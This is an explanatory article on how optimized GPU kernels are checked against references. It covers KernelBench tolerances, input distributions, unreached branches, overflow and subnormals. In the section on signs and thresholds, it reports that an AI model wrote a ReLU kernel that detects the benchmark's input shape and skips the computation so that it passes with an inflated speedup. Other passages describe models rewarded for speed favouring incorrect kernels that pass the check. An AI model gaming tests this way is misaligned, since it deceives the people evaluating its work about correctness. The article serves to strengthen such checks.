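# Random-Input Correctness Checks for Optimized Numerical Kernels: What They Miss and What Tests Better

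## How optimized kernels are checked

A kernel is a small program, usually for a graphics processing unit (GPU), that computes one numerical operation or a fused group of them, such as a matrix product followed by an addition and a rescaling. A neural network runs as a long sequence of kernels, so their speed strongly affects what the network costs to train and use. Engineers rewrite kernels to make them faster, and language models now write many of the new versions. A faulty rewrite often runs without crashing but makes the network produce subtly wrong numbers, as Zero to AI's tutorial *Kernel Validation* warns.

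Before accepting an optimized kernel, developers compare it with a reference, a trusted and usually slower implementation whose output is treated as correct. The standard check runs both programs on a few arrays of random numbers, all of one fixed shape, and accepts the kernel if the outputs agree within a fixed tolerance. Sarkar (2026) observes in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* that most kernel tests have this form, and that developers pick the tolerances by hand, copy them from one test to the next, and rarely revisit them.

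### Why engineers rewrite the same operation

PyTorch, a widely used Python library for neural networks, already has a kernel for every common operation. By default, it launches a separate kernel for each operation, and each kernel reads its inputs from GPU memory and writes its result back. For operations that need little arithmetic, these reads and writes take longer than the arithmetic itself. A fused kernel avoids most of them by combining several operations. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, which announces a benchmark for model-written kernels, gives an example in which the PyTorch code multiplies two matrices, halves the result, sums each row and scales the sums. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a kernel that does all four steps in one loop and runs about three times as fast.

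Some of the speedup can come from algebra. Another problem in the same benchmark builds a full square matrix from a list of diagonal entries and multiplies it by a second matrix. The result is the second matrix with each row scaled by the corresponding diagonal entry, and kernels that scale the rows directly ran more than 12 times as fast as the reference.

New hardware also forces rewrites. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FlashAttention, a fused kernel for the attention step of Transformer networks. FlashAttention appeared in 2022, five years after the Transformer, and adapting it to NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs took two years from the hardware's release. Delays like these help explain why people want to automate the work.

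### Why a correct rewrite rarely matches bit for bit

Computers store most non-integer numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions affects the result. Take fp16, a 16-bit format that keeps 11 significant binary digits. Between 2048 and 4096 it can represent only the even integers. Now add 2048, 1 and 1:

- (2048 + 1) + 1. The exact value of the bracket, 2049, lies halfway between 2048 and 2050. The usual rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last binary digit is zero, which is 2048. Adding the second 1 gives 2048 again.
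- 2048 + (1 + 1). The bracket is 2, and the total is 2050, exactly right.

The same thing happens in 32-bit arithmetic, only further out, at 16,777,216 + 1 + 1.

A GPU kernel splits a long sum among many threads and then combines the partial sums. Changing how the kernel divides the work, one of the main ways to speed it up, also changes the order of addition. A chain of separate fp16 kernels rounds every intermediate result to fp16 when writing it to memory, whereas a single fused kernel can keep it at higher precision until the end. Processors also have a fused multiply-add instruction, which computes a·b + c with one rounding instead of two.

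PyTorch itself typically accumulates the sums in half-precision matrix products in single precision, according to its documentation. It also offers TF32, a mode on recent NVIDIA GPUs that shortens the inputs of a 32-bit matrix product, for users whose networks don't need full precision.

So the reference has rounding errors too, and a test that required identical bits would reject most rewrites, including some that are more accurate than the reference. The differences can be tiny. In *Kernel Swapping Affects Model Performance*, Pramodith B compared two implementations of RMSNorm, an operation that divides each row by its root mean square, on normally distributed inputs. The largest difference in 32-bit arithmetic was 9.54 × 10^-7. That is 2^-20, the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers between 8 and 16, so it looks like a difference in the last binary digit of one of the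 larger outputs.

### The number formats

Most of what follows involves three formats, the 32-bit fp32 and the 16-bit fp16 and bf16. All three store a sign, an exponent and a fraction. A normal number has the form ±1.f × 2^e, where f is the fraction. Subnormal numbers, which are closer to zero than any normal number, have a leading 0 instead of a 1. They are evenly spaced, so they have fewer significant digits as they approach zero. The unit roundoff u is the largest relative error that one rounding to nearest can cause in the normal range.

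| Format | Exponent / fraction bits | Largest value | Smallest normal | Smallest subnormal | Unit roundoff u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 / 23 | 3.40 × 10^38 | 1.18 × 10^-38 | 1.40 × 10^-45 | 2^-24 ≈ 6.0 × 10^-8 |
| fp16 | 5 / 10 | 65,504 | 6.10 × 10^-5 | 5.96 × 10^-8 | 2^-11 ≈ 4.9 × 10^-4 |
| bf16 | 8 / 7 | 3.39 × 10^38 | 1.18 × 10^-38 | 9.18 × 10^-41 | 2^-8 ≈ 3.9 × 10^-3 |

Of the two 16-bit formats, fp16 is eight times as precise as bf16, but its largest finite value is 65,504, which a sum of squares can easily exceed. bf16 covers practically the whole range of fp32 but has only two or three significant decimal digits.

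### The check, step by step

KernelBench has 250 core problems: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 whole network architectures. For each problem, a language model receives a PyTorch reference implementation and has to write a faster replacement.

1. The harness (the program that runs the test) compiles the candidate. If compilation fails, the candidate fails.
2. The problem's own input function fills arrays of a prescribed shape with fresh random numbers.
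3. The harness runs the reference and the candidate on the same arrays. The two outputs must have the same shape, and every element must agree within the tolerance.
4. The harness repeats this until it has used five sets of inputs. The candidate passes only if it agrees on all five.
5. The harness times both programs, with three warm-up runs and then the mean of 100 timed runs. Only candidates that passed get credit for their speed.

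The version of *KernelBench* in Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's public collection of evaluations, keeps the five trials and 100 timed runs as defaults. It uses fp32 unless the user selects fp16 or bf16.

The tests use a single input shape because the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab wanted cheap, specialized kernels, and a kernel tuned to one size is good enough for a user who only needs that size. Using five random inputs is a compromise to limit running time. Ouyang and colleagues tested this choice by running 100 generated kernels on 5 and on 100 random inputs. In both settings, 50 kernels passed every trial and 19 produced wrong values in every trial. The other 31 failed to compile, crashed or returned an output of the wrong shape. No kernel passed some trials and failed others. *MultiKernelBench* (2025), which extends the idea to other kinds of accelerator, found the same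 pattern there and also settled on five inputs.

This is decent evidence that more draws *from the same distribution* seldom change the verdict, but very little evidence that the 50 passing kernels were correct. A kernel that fails only on inputs the generator never produces would pass all 5 trials, or all 100, and be counted among the 50. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, make the same objection to adding random trials. In their experiments, the official five-input check missed about one in six deliberately inserted faults.

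Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge the limits of random testing. They justify it by arguing that deciding whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent is impossible in general, and that neural-network kernels have simple control flow, so random data should exercise most of the arithmetic. They leave formal verification to future work.

### The tolerance

An output element o passes against the reference element r if

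|o − r| ≤ atol + rtol·|r|

The absolute tolerance atol is a fixed allowance, which matters most when r is close to zero. The relative tolerance rtol sets an allowance that grows with the size of r. The original KernelBench sets both to 10^-2. The lab calls this threshold generous and chose it deliberately so that kernels may change precision or use a different algorithm.

The paper's sample problem multiplies a 256 × 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 × 256 matrix, with every entry drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each output element is a sum of 131,072 products and has a typical size of √131,072, or about 362. Suppose the reference gives r = 362 and the candidate gives o = 360.5. The difference is 1.5 and the allowance is 0.01 + 0.01 × 362 = 3.63, so the element passes. For the kernel to pass, all 65,536 elements must pass on each of the five draws. If both tolerances were 10^-4, the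 allowance would be about 0.036, and this one element would make the kernel fail.

How strict a tolerance is depends on the format. drisspg (2025), in a blog post on choosing these thresholds, sets atol to zero, which turns the test into a bound on the relative error, |o − r|/|r| ≤ rtol. One correct rounding can cause a relative error of up to u, so an rtol below u can reject an output that is as accurate as the format allows. The original rtol of 10^-2 is under 3 unit roundoffs in bf16 and about 20 in fp16, but nearly 168,000 in fp32. In the earlier sum, r = 2050 and o = 2048 are both defensible fp16 answers. Their difference of 2 passes when atol and rtol are both 10^-2, which allows 20.51, but fails when both are 10^-4, which allows 0.2051.

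For this reason, some checks set a separate tolerance for each format. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) distinguishes KernelBench's "paper-era" check at 10^-2 from a hardened variant that uses 10^-4 for fp32. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) use 10^-3 for fp32 and 10^-2 for bf16. *AutoKernel* (2026), which describes a system that automatically searches for faster kernels, gives absolute tolerances of 10^-4 for fp32, 10^-2 for fp16 and 2 × 10^-2 for bf16. Du and colleagues still use the official check at 10^-2. Two kernels that "pass KernelBench" may therefore have been checked at fp32 tolerances that differ by a factor of 100, so readers have to look up which tolerance a given result used.

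For a leaderboard, KernelBench combines the verdict and the timing into fast_p, the fraction of problems for which the kernel passes the check and its speedup (reference time divided by kernel time) exceeds a threshold p. The same verdict and speedup can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a high score. Training then favours kernels that pass the check and run fast, even if they are incorrect.

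### Which random numbers

"Random inputs" can be drawn from a normal or a uniform distribution. PyTorch's `torch.randn` draws from the standard normal distribution, so about half the values are negative and about 95% lie between −2 and 2. `torch.rand` draws uniformly from 0 up to but not including 1, so no value is negative. The difference matters even for an operation as simple as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It changes about half the values in a normal sample but leaves a uniform sample unchanged.

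Published accounts disagree about which function KernelBench uses to generate random inputs. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, which announces a revised version, states that problems use `torch.randn` by default. Three published examples also use it: the matrix product in the original paper, the vector addition with which the lab illustrates the task format, and Sakana AI's adapted copy of what appears to be an original two-matrix problem ending in a ReLU. However, Zhang and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the original, write that standard testing uses `torch.rand`, and Du and colleagues also say the official inputs lie between 0 and 1. The input function for the mean-squared-error problem, reproduced in the bug report *Validation Vulnerability in MSELoss*, calls `torch.rand` for both arrays and scales one of them by a random factor.

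Many input functions probably switched to `torch.rand` in v0.1, and the sentence in the announcement probably describes the earlier version. Enlarging the problems was one of the main changes in v0.1, and the uniform examples are huge. The bug report concerns arrays of 32,768 × 32,768 elements, and Du and colleagues describe a softmax over 393,216 elements. The `torch.randn` examples come from the original release or look like copies of it. Results from 2025 and 2026 may rest on different distributions, so anyone relying on a KernelBench result should read the input function for that problem.

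The lab enlarged the problems because dozens of them had finished within microseconds, and the fixed overhead of launching a kernel could dominate the measured time. It rescaled the single operations and short sequences to run for 1 to 15 milliseconds on an NVIDIA H100. The ReLU problem, for instance, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

v0.1 also repaired problems whose outputs carried little information. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), a study by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had dropped tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, no larger than atol itself, as well as tasks whose outputs barely changed from one random seed to the next. By the lab's count METR's filters removed 43 tasks. In one kind of case a softmax followed a global mean, which left it a single number to normalize, so the output was 1 whatever the input. The lab fixed most such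 problems, replaced a few, and kept some that METR had flagged because they reflect real use.

The last change widens the choice of inputs, because standard normal data can miss numerical bugs. The lab added `torch.rand_mix`, which can also draw from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1, from the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution, or from distributions with only positive values. It is used only if a user swaps it in. *KernelBenchX* (2026), a separate benchmark, builds a second distribution into the test. It runs a standard mode with normal inputs, then an outlier mode that multiplies about one value in a thousand by 50.

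## Values and branches that a normal sample rarely reaches

Many kernels have branches that handle only certain values. For example, an activation function may cap large inputs, and a loss function may skip marked elements. A test can reveal a mistake in such a branch only if some test value reaches it, and the probability of that is easy to calculate for random inputs.

Suppose a fault causes an error larger than the tolerance only when an input element falls in a certain region, and each random draw lands there with probability p. If a trial uses m independent elements, all of them miss the region with probability (1 − p)^m. So k trials expose the fault with probability

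1 − (1 − p)^(mk)

For small p this is close to 1 − e^(−pmk), where pmk is the expected number of elements in the region. The test catches the fault 95% of the time if that number is 3, but only about 1% of the time if it is 0.01. Only the product of m and k matters, so five trials on a million elements have the same chance of catching the fault as one trial on five million.

The formula also helps explain why none of the 100 kernels that Ouyang and colleagues tested passed some trials and failed others. For a kernel to fail between 5% and 95% of trials, p must lie between about 0.05/m and 3/m. That range is narrow compared with the values p can take, which run from one half down to 10^-89 (in an example below), so most faults of this kind make a kernel fail nearly every trial or nearly none.

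Five passes alone are weak evidence that a kernel is correct. A kernel that fails each trial with probability q passes all five with probability (1 − q)^5, which drops to 5% at q = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 45%. A hundred passes would lower it to about 3%, but both bounds hold only for further trials from the same distribution. If that distribution almost never produces inputs that trigger the fault, more trials only make the estimate of a near-zero failure rate more precise.

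Samples from the standard normal distribution almost never contain large values. The largest magnitude among a million draws is typically about 5.0, and a thousand times as many draws raise it only to about 6.2. A tester would need about 2 × 10^88 draws to expect even one beyond ±20.

Real generators can have an even lower limit. The common Box–Muller method turns a uniform random number u into a normal one whose magnitude is at most √(−2 ln u). If the smallest u the generator can supply is 2^-24, the method never produces a magnitude above 5.77.

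### A missing clamp

ReLU6 is ReLU with its output capped at 6, so ReLU6(x) = min(max(x, 0), 6). A kernel that omits the cap and returns max(x, 0) is wrong for every x above 6. With atol and rtol both at 10^-2, the tolerance around the correct answer of 6 is 0.01 + 0.01 × 6 = 0.07, so the test detects the error only when x exceeds 6.07. The probability that a standard normal draw exceeds 6.07 is about 6.4 × 10^-10.

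In Sakana AI's copy of an early KernelBench problem, the input tensor has 128 × 4096 = 524,288 elements. Five trials at that size draw 2.6 million elements, with an expected 0.0017 visible errors, so the test catches the fault 0.17% of the time. A hundred trials would raise that to 3.3%.

The current ReLU problem uses a much larger array, which Zhang and colleagues report as 4096 × 393,216, or 1.6 billion elements. If those elements were normally distributed, a single trial would contain about one visible error on average and would catch the fault 64% of the time. Five trials would catch it 99.4% of the time. The array has enough elements that the rare values that expose the fault are likely to appear, provided the generator can produce values above 6.07.

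But the current problem draws its inputs uniformly between 0 and 1, so p is exactly zero and testing more elements doesn't help. Zhang and colleagues' hardened check also tries the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, but it would miss this fault too, because its largest input is just under 3.

A single 7 anywhere in the input would expose the error, because the reference would return 6 and the kernel 7, a difference far beyond the allowance. Random data can also expose it if the values are spread widely enough. Multiplying the smaller normal tensor by 3 would produce about 11,000 visible errors in one trial. The Laplace distribution, one of the options in KernelBench's `torch.rand_mix`, would produce about 600.

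### Signs and thresholds

GPT-5.5, one of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, exploited the fact that ReLU leaves uniform inputs unchanged. It wrote a ReLU kernel that returns its input unchanged if the input has the benchmark's shape and runs a correct ReLU otherwise. The kernel passed the standard check with a reported speedup of 374 times. Negated inputs exposed it, with errors of up to 1.0, and normally distributed inputs would have done so too. Varying the shape would not have helped, because the kernel computes the right answer for every other shape.

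Of the four input sets in the hardened check, the negated one caught the most failures. Flipping the sign is about the simplest change a tester could make, so this suggests that the original distribution is narrow.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper on benchmark design, gives two more KernelBench examples that uniform random inputs test poorly, relu(x − 2) and mean(softmax(x)). The two have different problems. When x is between 0 and 1, relu(x − 2) is always 0, so a kernel that returns zeros without reading its input passes. Standard normal inputs would fix the relu example, because about one value in 44 exceeds 2.

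Better test inputs cannot fix a problem whose correct output is the same for every input, such as mean(softmax(x)). Softmax turns a row of d numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1, so their mean is always 1/d. A kernel that just returns 1/d is correct, but it is no evidence that anyone can write a fast softmax. Zhang and colleagues excluded three problems of this kind, whose correct output is always zero. One of them reduces each row to its maximum and then subtracts the mean of that single number, which is the number itself.

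Ordinary random data almost never reaches some branches. Softplus, the function log(1 + e^x), is almost equal to x when x is large, and by default PyTorch returns x when x is above 20. A standard normal draw exceeds 20 with probability 2.8 × 10^-89, so a kernel could return any value in that branch and still pass. A kernel that omits the branch is even harder to catch, because the plain formula agrees with PyTorch until e^x overflows.

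Du and colleagues describe a similar case in softmax. Implementations normally subtract the largest element of a row before taking exponentials, to prevent overflow. When the inputs are below 1, the exponentials are all small, so a kernel can pass the test with or without the subtraction.

The table gives the probability that one element lands in each region under four distributions. The last row, for exact ties, assumes the generator draws a real number and rounds it to fp32.

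| Region | Normal(0, 1) | Uniform [0, 1) | Laplace(0, 1) | Lognormal(0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative branch of ReLU, visible error (x < −0.01) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Missing cap in ReLU6, visible error (x > 6.07) | 6.4 × 10^-10 | 0 | 1.2 × 10^-3 | 3.6 × 10^-2 |
| Large-input branch of softplus (x > 20) | 2.8 × 10^-89 | 0 | 1.0 × 10^-9 | 1.4 × 10^-3 |
| Exact tie (x = 0.5 or −0.5) | 3.1 × 10^-8 | 4.5 × 10^-8 | 2.7 × 10^-8 | 2.8 × 10^-8 |

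Heavier-tailed inputs are far more likely to cross thresholds, but no more likely to contain ties. Of the distributions here, the lognormal has the heaviest tail, but like the uniform, it never produces negative numbers.

### Ties and special labels

Hardshrink is an activation function that returns 0 when |x| ≤ λ and returns x unchanged otherwise, with a default threshold λ of 0.5. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) reports a fault in the version from attorch, a library that reimplements parts of PyTorch in the GPU language Triton. Attorch's kernel keeps an input exactly equal to the threshold, so it returns 0.5 for an input of 0.5 instead of 0. Its results are correct on either side of the threshold. Vu and Tan found the fault with a symbolic checker, which analyzes all input values at once.

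They describe such values as needles in a haystack, which is fair for fp32 tensors of ordinary size. A normal draw rounds to exactly ±0.5 about once in 32 million elements, so five trials on 524,288 elements would catch the fault about 8% of the time. A tensor of 1.6 billion fp32 elements would contain about 50 such values. Such values are much more common in bf16, which has far fewer numbers near 0.5. About one normal draw in 485 rounds to ±0.5 in that format, so a test on a few thousand elements would almost certainly expose the same fault. Planting two such values by hand takes less compute than testing a very large tensor and doesn't depend on how the generator rounds.

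Special labels are worse, because a typical generator never produces them. In language model training, the cross-entropy loss compares the model's prediction at each position with the correct token. The loss should skip padding positions, which carry a special label (−100 by default in PyTorch). A test that draws labels at random from the valid tokens never includes −100, so p is zero again.

For example, if three real positions have losses of 1, 2 and 3 and a fourth position is padding, the correct mean loss is 2. A kernel that counts the padding as a loss of 0 and divides by 4 returns 1.5. The two calculations give the same result when the test data has no padding.

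Vu and Tan studied 82 bugs in 23 libraries and attributed seven to values that the existing tests rarely or never supplied, such as labels that mark elements to ignore. The count is rough because they assigned each bug to one primary cause and their checker can find only some kinds of bug. They judged that testing every possible input would catch all seven, which means that the comparison with the reference was sound and the tests missed these bugs because of their inputs.

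*RESOLVE* (2026) describes a validation system for GPU kernels that includes such values in its ordinary test data. The system draws inputs from ten families of distributions, chosen separately for each operation. These families supply awkward magnitudes, ties, masks, indices, lengths and sentinel values (reserved values such as the −100 above).

### Faults that need many elements to line up

A single element has been enough to expose each fault so far. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) describes a fault that shows up only when a whole column of elements has suitable values. The KernelBench problem applies a transposed convolution, takes the smallest of 16 channels at each position, sums the 64 results in each column, and applies the GELU activation function. An AI-written kernel merges the minimum and the sum. It adds the 64 numbers by repeatedly adding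 one half to the other, but the loop stops one step early, so the kernel leaves out half the column.

The sum is therefore wrong on practically every input. The test still passes because the next step, GELU, is nearly flat for strongly negative numbers. With KernelBench's default inputs, the values after the convolution are roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.13. The smallest of 16 such values is usually between −0.4 and −0.1, and half a column of these minimums adds up to between −10 and −4. GELU turns both a half-column sum of −7 and a full-column sum of −14 into almost exactly 0.

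The error exceeds the tolerance of 10^-2 only if the half-column sum is above about −2.7. Biberstein and colleagues simulated 400,000 output locations. The sum never rose above −3.7, and the two programs never differed by more than 5 × 10^-4, a twentieth of the tolerance. Each trial produces 128 × 64 such sums, so the simulation covers about 49 trials' worth.

Moderate values are enough to expose the error. If every value after the convolution were 0.13, one standard deviation above the mean, the half-column sum would be 4.16 and the full sum 8.32. GELU leaves numbers of that size almost unchanged, so the error would be more than 4. But independent draws practically never give a column in which the smallest of 16 values is positive at position after position. Heavier tails wouldn't obviously help, since they also make very negative minima more likely. A structured input that pushes the whole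 column upwards does help.

### Averages that hardly move

A larger tensor makes the ReLU6 fault easier to catch, but it can hide a fault in a kernel that computes an average. The mean of many independent numbers is close to its expected value, so a kernel that reads only some of them gets nearly the same answer.

*Validation Vulnerability in MSELoss*, issue 97 in the KernelBench repository, reports this problem for the mean squared error, the average of (prediction − target)² over all elements. Both arrays are uniform, and a common random factor s between 0 and 1 scales the predictions. Since a uniform number has mean 1/2 and mean square 1/3, the expected result is

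s²/3 − s/2 + 1/3

and it doesn't depend on the number of elements. For s = 1 it is 1/6.

Suppose a kernel averages the squared differences of only 4,096 of the 32,768 × 32,768 elements, or one in 262,144. For s = 1, one squared difference has a standard deviation of 0.197, so the average of 4,096 has a standard deviation of 0.197/64, or about 0.0031. The original tolerance allows an error of 0.01 + 0.01/6 ≈ 0.0117, nearly four times as large, so the kernel passes a single trial about 99.98% of the time. For s near 0, this falls to about 99.6%. At a tolerance of 10^-4, the kernel would have to read about 11 million elements, still only about 1% of the tensor, to pass 95% of single trials.

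A kernel whose loop stops early by mistake will usually still divide by the full number of elements. If it reads half the tensor, it returns about 0.083 instead of 0.167, and the test easily catches the error. The test is more likely to miss a kernel that divides by the number of elements it has read. A programmer is unlikely to write that by accident, but it is an obvious shortcut for a model rewarded for speed.

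The earlier version of the problem, with 524,288 standard normal elements, was a better test. Its expected result is 2 and a squared difference has a standard deviation of 2.83, so a kernel that reads 4,096 elements passes only about half of single trials, and all five about 3% of the time. To pass 95% of single trials, it must read about 32,000 elements, or 6% of the tensor. For a tensor of 32,768 × 32,768 normal elements, it must read about 34,000. The required number barely changes with the size of the tensor, so a kernel can skip a larger share of a larger tensor and still pass.

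The issue proposes drawing both inputs from a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.5. This distribution has a finite mean but an infinite mean square, so the average squared difference grows roughly as the cube root of the number of elements. The full tensor has 2^18 times as many elements as the sample of 4,096, so its result would typically be about 2^6 = 64 times as large, and the shortcut would fail. However, a few enormous elements would then supply most of the result, and a mistake that affects only ordinary elements may change it too little to be detected. A gentler remedy is to give different parts of the tensor different averages, for instance by adding a constant to the last quarter. A kernel that reads only the beginning would then get the wrong answer.

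Concentration can also occur in an intermediate value. KernelBench's softmax problem has rows of 393,216 uniform random numbers. Softmax divides the exponential of each element by the sum of the exponentials in its row. For rows this long, that sum is always close to 675,700, with a standard deviation of about 0.05%. A kernel could skip the sum, divide by that constant, and stay well within a relative tolerance of 10^-2.

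Martínez and Sorensen (2026) report in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* that KernelBench accepted an even cruder softmax kernel, whose final loop skips half the output positions. The correct outputs are around 2.5 × 10^-6, far below the absolute tolerance of 10^-4 in their check, so the check did not detect the missing values.

### The value at the faulty step

The tail probabilities above apply to the value that reaches the faulty step, which is the raw input only if that step comes first. Suppose a kernel computes a matrix product like KernelBench's, but with 4,096 products of standard normal numbers in each sum, and then applies ReLU6. The sums have a standard deviation of √4096 = 64, so 46% of the values reaching ReLU6 exceed 6.07, and the first trial exposes a missing cap. Normal test data is therefore adequate for finding that fault in that kernel.

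But neural networks usually scale their weights to prevent such growth. PyTorch's standard linear layer initially draws its weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs. With standard normal inputs, its outputs have a standard deviation of about 0.58 whatever n is. A cap at 6 is then more than ten standard deviations away, and p drops to about 4 × 10^-26. In the convolution that Biberstein and colleagues analysed, the standard deviation at the step before the fault was also small, at 0.13. A test with normal inputs that easily catches a missing cap after a raw matrix product will therefore almost certainly miss it after a freshly initialized layer.

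Uniform matrices cause the opposite problem, because ReLU6 caps every output. Before the cap, each output is a sum of 4,096 products of uniform numbers between 0 and 1, with a mean of 1,024 and a standard deviation of only 14, so all of them are far above 6. The test would catch a missing cap, but it would also accept a kernel that skips the matrix product and fills the output with sixes.

Before trusting a pass, a tester can check for unreached branches by running the reference on the test inputs and counting how many values take each side of every branch. If the count for a side is zero, the test provides no evidence about that side, however many trials the kernel passes.

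## Overflow, subnormals, NaN and infinity

Floating-point arithmetic has branches that don't appear in a kernel's source code. A result too large for its format becomes infinity. A nonzero result below the smallest normal number becomes subnormal, or zero if the hardware or compiler has disabled subnormals. An operation with no meaningful answer, such as 0/0 or ∞ − ∞, returns NaN. On a CPU, these events can set a status flag or interrupt the program. NVIDIA GPUs have neither mechanism, as *Testing GPU Numerics* (2024) points out, so a kernel continues with the resulting value.

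*An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection* (Rathnasuriya, Majoju and colleagues, 2025) classified 397 bugs reported on GitHub. About 12% concerned special values such as NaN and infinity. Another 97 were precision bugs. Rounding and casting errors each made up about a third of these, which leaves roughly 30 for overflow and underflow. These shares don't measure how often such bugs occur, because the search terms for part of the sample included "nan", "overflow" and "infinity".

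### Overflow

The largest fp32 number is just under 2^128, so e^x overflows once x exceeds 128 × ln 2, or about 88.7. The threshold is almost the same in bf16. In fp16 it is ln 65,504, or about 11.1.

A softmax kernel that doesn't subtract the row maximum goes wrong as soon as one element passes the threshold:

| Row | Format | Exponentials | Output without subtraction | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
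| 1, 2, 3 | fp16 or fp32 | 2.7, 7.4, 20.1 | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 |
| 4, 8, 12 | fp16 | 54.6, 2,980, ∞ | 0, 0, NaN | 0.0003, 0.018, 0.982 |
| 30, 60, 90 | fp32 | 1.1 × 10^13, 1.1 × 10^26, ∞ | 0, 0, NaN | almost exactly 0, 0, 1 |

In the last two rows the sum of the exponentials is infinite, so dividing by it turns finite exponentials into 0 and infinite ones into NaN. Subtracting the maximum input before exponentiating makes the largest exponential 1, so nothing can overflow.

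A standard normal draw exceeds 11.1 with a probability of about 7 × 10^-29, so the standard check won't find this fault even in fp16. Zhang and colleagues multiply inputs between 0 and 1 by 3, partly to provoke overflow in exponentials, but a softmax applied directly to the scaled inputs computes no exponential above e^3, or about 20. The outlier mode in KernelBenchX works much better. It multiplies a few normal values by 50, so a tensor of 524,288 elements would contain about 20 values above 88.7.

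Squaring overflows only for larger inputs, starting at about 1.8 × 10^19 in fp32 and 256 in fp16. In fp16, the square of 256 is 65,536, which becomes infinity, while the square of the next smaller number, 255.875, is about 65,472 and still fits.

RMSNorm divides a row by the square root of the mean of its squares. For the row (3, 4), that mean is 12.5 and the output is about (0.85, 1.13). The correct output for (300, 400) is the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid division by zero. But a kernel that squares in fp16 gets two infinities, divides by infinity and returns (0, 0). A developer who only checks the output for NaN or infinity will miss the error.

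The longer the row, the smaller the elements that can make its sum of squares overflow. For 4,096 elements, the sum reaches the fp16 limit when the root mean square is about 4. A standard normal row of that length has a sum of squares of about 4,096, which is safe, but multiplying the row by 5 raises the sum to about 102,400, which overflows.

Well-written kernels avoid this by reducing in a wider format. Normalization kernels in Triton usually load bf16 inputs, convert them to fp32, sum in fp32 and store the result in bf16 (Shi, 2026, *Beyond atol and rtol*). A rewrite that drops the conversion for fp16 inputs has the fault above, and testing on normal data of ordinary length won't reveal it.

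Some overflows are harmless. The sigmoid function can be computed as 1/(1 + e^(−x)). At x = −100, e^100 overflows in fp32 and the kernel returns 1/∞ = 0, which is correct to more than 40 decimal places. The algebraically identical formula e^x/(1 + e^x) returns ∞/∞ = NaN at x = 100, where the answer is 1. So a tester has to trace an infinity to the output to know whether it causes an error.

Allred, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FlowFPX*, traced floating-point exceptions in a shallow-water simulation run with too large a time step. The program squared −1.5 × 10^31, which overflowed to infinity, and elsewhere it subtracted −∞ from −∞ and got NaN. The plot of the current then had large blank regions.

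### Subnormals and flush-to-zero

With subnormal numbers, results below the smallest normal number (2^-126 in fp32) lose precision gradually as they shrink instead of becoming zero immediately. This gradual underflow guarantees that subtracting two different numbers never gives zero. For example, 1.5 × 2^-126 − 2^-126 is the subnormal number 2^-127.

Flush-to-zero replaces subnormal results with 0. A program that checks that x and y differ before dividing by x − y can then still divide by zero.

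Developers give up correct handling of subnormals for speed. NVIDIA gives the example of `rsqrtf`, the reciprocal square root, which needs only a single hardware instruction plus extra code to handle subnormals. In a simulation that adds a constant to every squared distance, the extra code is unnecessary because subnormals never reach the function.

NVIDIA's compiler, nvcc, flushes subnormals to zero when a developer sets `-ftz=true`, according to NVIDIA's *nvcc Compiler Switches*. Many developers turn flushing on indirectly by setting `--use_fast_math`. According to *How does --use_fast_math affect division precision in CUDA?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, that flag enables flushing, less precise division and square roots, and fused multiply-adds.

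On CPUs, linking a program with GCC's `-ffast-math` adds start-up code that disables subnormals for the whole application (kristerw, 2021, *Optimizations enabled by -ffast-math*). If the reference runs on the CPU in such a program, it may also flush subnormals to zero, and the comparison then shows no difference.

Random inputs are unlikely to expose any of this. A standard normal draw is subnormal in fp32 with probability 9.4 × 10^-39. Zhang and colleagues multiply their inputs by 0.01, but typical values are still more than 35 orders of magnitude above the subnormal range.

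The fp16 range is much narrower, so a million normal draws rounded to fp16 contain about 49 subnormals. Suppose a kernel should return its positive inputs unchanged but flushes all fp16 subnormals to zero. Every affected output has a relative error of 100%, but the absolute error is at most 6.1 × 10^-5, so the kernel passes with an atol of 10^-2 or even 10^-4.

PyTorch's `assert_close` would catch this flushing. Shi reports its fp16 defaults as an rtol of 10^-3 and an atol of 10^-5, and if half of the 49 values are positive, about 20 would exceed that allowance. However, nvcc's option flushes only single-precision numbers, and an fp16 subnormal becomes a normal number when a kernel converts it to fp32. The more realistic risk is therefore that the option flushes a subnormal fp32 intermediate. No tolerance on the inputs' scale would reveal that error unless a later step magnified it.

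Three kinds of step do that:

- Division. 1/(5 × 10^-39) is 2 × 10^38, which fp32 can hold. With the divisor flushed to zero, the result is infinity. Likewise, 2 × 10^-39 divided by 4 × 10^-39 should be 0.5 but becomes 0/0, which is NaN. Gradual underflow doesn't make division safe everywhere, because the reciprocals of the smallest subnormals overflow anyway. *Testing GPU Numerics* gives the double-precision example 1/10^-309.
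- Logarithms. In a row of two scores, 0 and −90, softmax gives the second a probability of e^-90, or 8.2 × 10^-40. Its logarithm is −90. If the kernel flushes the probability, the logarithm is −∞ and the cross-entropy loss for that label is infinite instead of 90. Gradual underflow extends the usable gap between scores from about 87 to about 104. A kernel can avoid the problem by computing the logarithm of the softmax directly, without storing the probability.
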